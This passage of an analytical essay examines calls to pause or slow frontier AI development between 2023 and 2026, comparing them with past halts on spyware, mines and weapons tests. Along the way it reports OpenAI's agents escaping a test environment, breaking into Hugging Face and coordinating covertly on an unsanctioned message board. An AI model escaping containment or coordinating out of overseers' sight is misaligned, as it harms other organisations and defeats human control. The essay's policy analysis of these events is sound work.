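| Open letter, March 2023 | A halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months passing | 1: politicians discussed it |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition on developing it | Scientific consensus and public support | 1 at most: no government is known to have adopted it |
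| Anthropic, June 2026 | The option to slow or pause | None, since nothing would stop yet | 2: OpenAI backed the same idea in July |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | American support for tools to slow AI research | None, for the same reason | 2: two companies endorsed it, but the president did not |
| Amodei, September 2026: slower progress | Limits on pace across the industry | Evaluators confirming that safeguards are adequate | 2: Altman and Musk agreed |
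| Amodei, September 2026: evaluators | Access for outside inspectors | None; the access is ongoing | 4 at Anthropic, where they have started work |

The only call to reach step 4 was for inspection, which does not slow anything by itself. By November, Amodei was proposing a law with speed limits on recursive self-improvement, but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

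OpenAI did slow down in 2026, but after an accident. In July its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) later reported that the pause covered parts of its work on new models. In August OpenAI also said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. That slowdown lasted about three months at most, since OpenAI had released an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

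### What companies promised on their own

Some companies had written pause conditions into their safety policies before the calls of 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies similarly promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

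Competition has since weakened two of these policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. TIME reported that the new policy committed Anthropic to a delay only if it judged that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down.

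These revisions resemble Google's decision to drop its rule on weapons, but the pause conditions had included a specific trigger, so outsiders could at least see what had changed.

Companies have been more willing to hold back a finished model than to stop training the next one. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for nine months because it feared misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish how much better the model was at finding them.

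On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction on Mythos had given the defenders about two months' head start. The restriction reached step 4 on the outcome scale, and nobody outside Anthropic had called for it. Anthropic bore some of the cost, since it could have sold the model widely in April. However, it continued training, and nobody outside the company could have enforced the restriction.

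### What the US government stopped

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Access returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. That month the president had signed an order for a "voluntary framework" that let officials examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the result was a licensing system in practice.

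In June, one department halted two leading models for 19 days, which three years of open letters had not achieved. The halt was narrower than the letters had called for, because a developer that withdraws a model from customers can still train another. The conditions for ending it were also less clear. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials would not disclose how the framework worked, so a company can't easily know what would trigger the next halt.

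The administration that rejected a general slowdown thus acted against particular products, much as the Biden administration penalised a few spyware vendors without halting the trade. Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* describes a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States after Washington cut off access to a model without consulting anyone abroad.

### Do the earlier explanations fit?

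#### The number of developers and chip makers

Very few companies can train the most capable models, far fewer than the dozens of known spyware vendors. The six companies at the White House were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and Nvidia mainly sells chips. Chinese developers were not there, but one argument in thezvi's post is that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

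The chip industry is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips for training large models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines that TSMC uses. A government with power over any of these firms is somewhat like the Tokugawa rulers who gathered Japan's gunsmiths in one city. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips.

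The US government restricts sales to slow China. On the day Amodei called for a slowdown, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's public policy chief, asked the government to keep blocking sales to "adversarial nations," according to Berkowitz. One-sided restrictions give Chinese leaders little reason to accept a mutual pause, although American officials could later offer to ease them in exchange for one.

#### Whether outsiders can see a training run

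Large data centres are easy to find because of their size and power consumption, but it is hard to tell what happens inside them because developers train new models and serve existing customers on the same kinds of chips. A secret training run is therefore harder to detect than a large nuclear test. Progress also depends on more than the largest runs. Amodei attributes the acceleration since the summer of 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors, and outsiders counting chips could miss much of that work.

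Amodei's evaluators are meant to solve this problem by working on site. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in some banks, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal authority, Anthropic's evaluators are there by invitation, and without legislation the company could ask them to leave.

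Outside investigators can learn a lot after an accident. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board before the Hugging Face attack. But to enforce a pause, evaluators would need to find such activity while the work was under way, at every company that might gain from breaking the pause.

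#### The cost of stopping first

The United States had already carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests when it stopped testing. An AI company that stops has no comparable reserve to rely on, because customers can move to a better model within weeks. Investors add to the pressure to continue, now that Anthropic has gone public in a record flotation in November. However, OpenAI said in September that it would put off its own share sale that year while it worked on safety.

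Companies have quickly matched each other's easy steps. OpenAI followed Anthropic on evaluators the same day, much as Microsoft followed IBM and Amazon in 2020. No company has yet announced a slower pace that others could match. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei wanted a waiver from US antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate. His concern is fair, since an agreement among competitors to hold back products can be illegal, but a company could still slow down alone. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before acting on safety.

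Amodei proposes limiting the speed of AI development instead of halting it. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. The comparison is weaker than it looks because missiles are easy to count, while there is no agreed way to measure the speed of AI research.

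#### Governments as customers and sponsors

Kaye had to ask spyware's main customers to suspend the trade. Advocates of an AI slowdown have a similar problem with the US government, which buys AI for its armed forces and punished Anthropic in early 2026 for limiting how they could use it. The president also treats AI leadership as a contest with China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also describes Congress as divided and inactive, and expects little legislation or global cooperation before a major incident.

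An incident might not be enough to move governments either. Two months after the Hugging Face breach, Trump dismissed the calls for AI regulation and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). The breach did contribute to the industry's change of position. This fits the earlier cases, in which scandals moved the actors whose reputations were at stake more than the governments that relied on the technology.

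#### The exit condition

The six-month limit on the proposed 2023 pause was easy to check but a poor measure of safety, and the laboratories could have waited it out, as California's police could with the state's body-camera moratorium. Amodei thinks the pause "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

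He has a point about what researchers could have learned, but the letter did propose that laboratories and outside experts use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Amodei's embedded evaluators are a version of the same idea three and a half years later. If the companies had spent part of 2023 agreeing on how outsiders would inspect them, they would have had working arrangements before their agents started breaking into other firms.

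The October 2025 conditions are about safety, but they are hard to check because no institution can declare that a scientific consensus exists, and opponents could always find a dissenting expert. Microsoft's condition for selling facial recognition to American police, a national law, is much easier to check. A workable condition for AI would probably need to be just as concrete, such as a model passing tests that an outside body had chosen in advance.

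### Where the comparison fails

An AI pause would be harder in some respects than the earlier cases suggest. Each of those halts covered a fairly distinct act, such as exporting a mine or running a face search for the police, while advanced AI has thousands of uses, many of them clearly good. Delaying medical research also harms people, though nobody can identify them in advance. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A halt on anti-satellite missiles causes little harm of this kind.

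A breach of an AI pause could also matter more. Russia's 2021 missile test created debris but did little to improve its next weapon. A company that secretly continued recursive self-improvement during a pause could gain a lead that kept growing by itself. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, so a later halt could not withdraw the model.

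In other respects AI is a more promising case. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now say their own industry should slow down, whereas NSO never asked governments to restrict spyware and large arms manufacturers did not sign the pledge on autonomous weapons. AI companies' staff also have leverage. Google's employees pushed it out of one military contract in 2018, and the 1,376 signatories of July include people the laboratories would find very hard to replace.

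Advanced AI also endangers the people who build it. Spyware harms the people its customers choose to spy on, whereas a developer can lose control of its own AI, as OpenAI did in July. This gives governments reason to worry no matter which country is ahead, which may be why the United States and China agreed in September on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a small step, but talks on autonomous weapons have produced nothing like it between the two countries.

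The industry's support has its own limits. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was arguing for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic. Rules that only large companies can afford would help Anthropic, but its self-interest doesn't explain why so many of its competitors' employees signed in July. A simpler test is what the callers gave up. The United States stopped selling mines and testing missiles against satellites before asking others to do the same. Amodei has made a real concession by giving up some secrecy, but he has not publicly committed Anthropic to slowing down regardless of what other companies do.

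### Three answers to the same evidence

Some people value these calls even if nobody obeys them. The blogger thezvi thinks the July statement made a good outcome more likely, because it showed how many insiders were worried and because governments that prepare no tools in advance will have only bad ones in an emergency. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic for similar reasons. Heyns's call offers some support for this view, since it started a diplomatic process, though it stopped no weapons. The July statement also shows small signs of influence in 2026, when Amodei took the word "pacing" from it. He had signed the statement, so this is weaker evidence than if a government minister had used the word.

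Heyns's case also shows that such a process can go on for years while the technology advances. Others therefore doubt that anything short of a verified agreement will work. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, wrote that no actor is willing to stop alone and that survival depends on coordinating a slowdown. His colleague Jason Wolfe wanted "credible, verifiable international coordination", because transparency at home would not end an international race. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the statement too mild, arguing that the authorities would close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

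The halt on nuclear testing supports the first half of what Gao and Wolfe want more than the second, because it has lasted with good detection and no treaty in force. A pause on AI might likewise begin without a treaty if the United States and China could each see what the other was doing. Otherwise, each would have to trust a rival, and a pause that only one side observes may not last. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1985 but resumed in 1987 after the United States did not join.

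Some opponents of any pause, such as Amodei, otherwise want stricter rules. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. Trump and his allies go further and dismiss the danger as exaggerated or the warnings as self-serving.

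The China argument is the strongest of these against a pause by one country, but it assumes that Chinese leaders would refuse a joint one, and no American government has tested that with a serious offer. The argument from benefits is strong against a pause of many years but fairly weak against one of a few months. Companies and their critics disagree about whether the companies can build powerful AI safely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

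### The British compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, warning that it might soon improve itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain will use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

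Although the compact is not a pause, its rule that humans must stay in control could amount to one if a government applied it to AI systems that design their successors. That makes the compact a useful test of what a nonbinding call can now achieve. So far it has reached step 2 at most, and only for Britain, which is five days into its campaign.

The G20 has some advantages over the forums that Heyns and Kaye used, since its members include the United States, China and most other countries with a large stake in AI. But it works by consensus, so any member can weaken the text, as Russia and the United States did with the autonomous weapons mandate in November. Britain itself joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that the text was not clear enough about global governance.

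Burnham's approach is more worrying. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that he wants international principles before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. In the mine and anti-satellite halts, national action came first. Britain has less to give up than the United States because it has few leading developers of its own, but Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and would have to obey a British law there.

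Burnham's interest is also recent. As Burnham prepared to take office, Manthorpe reported that AI was not a priority for him, and another crisis could displace it before the G20 leaders meet. If the compact goes ahead, the first draft should show whether it names an act that governments must stop and whether anyone other than the signatories will check. A British bill with a power to halt unsafe models, introduced before the summit, would give Burnham something to offer other governments that Heyns and Kaye never had.
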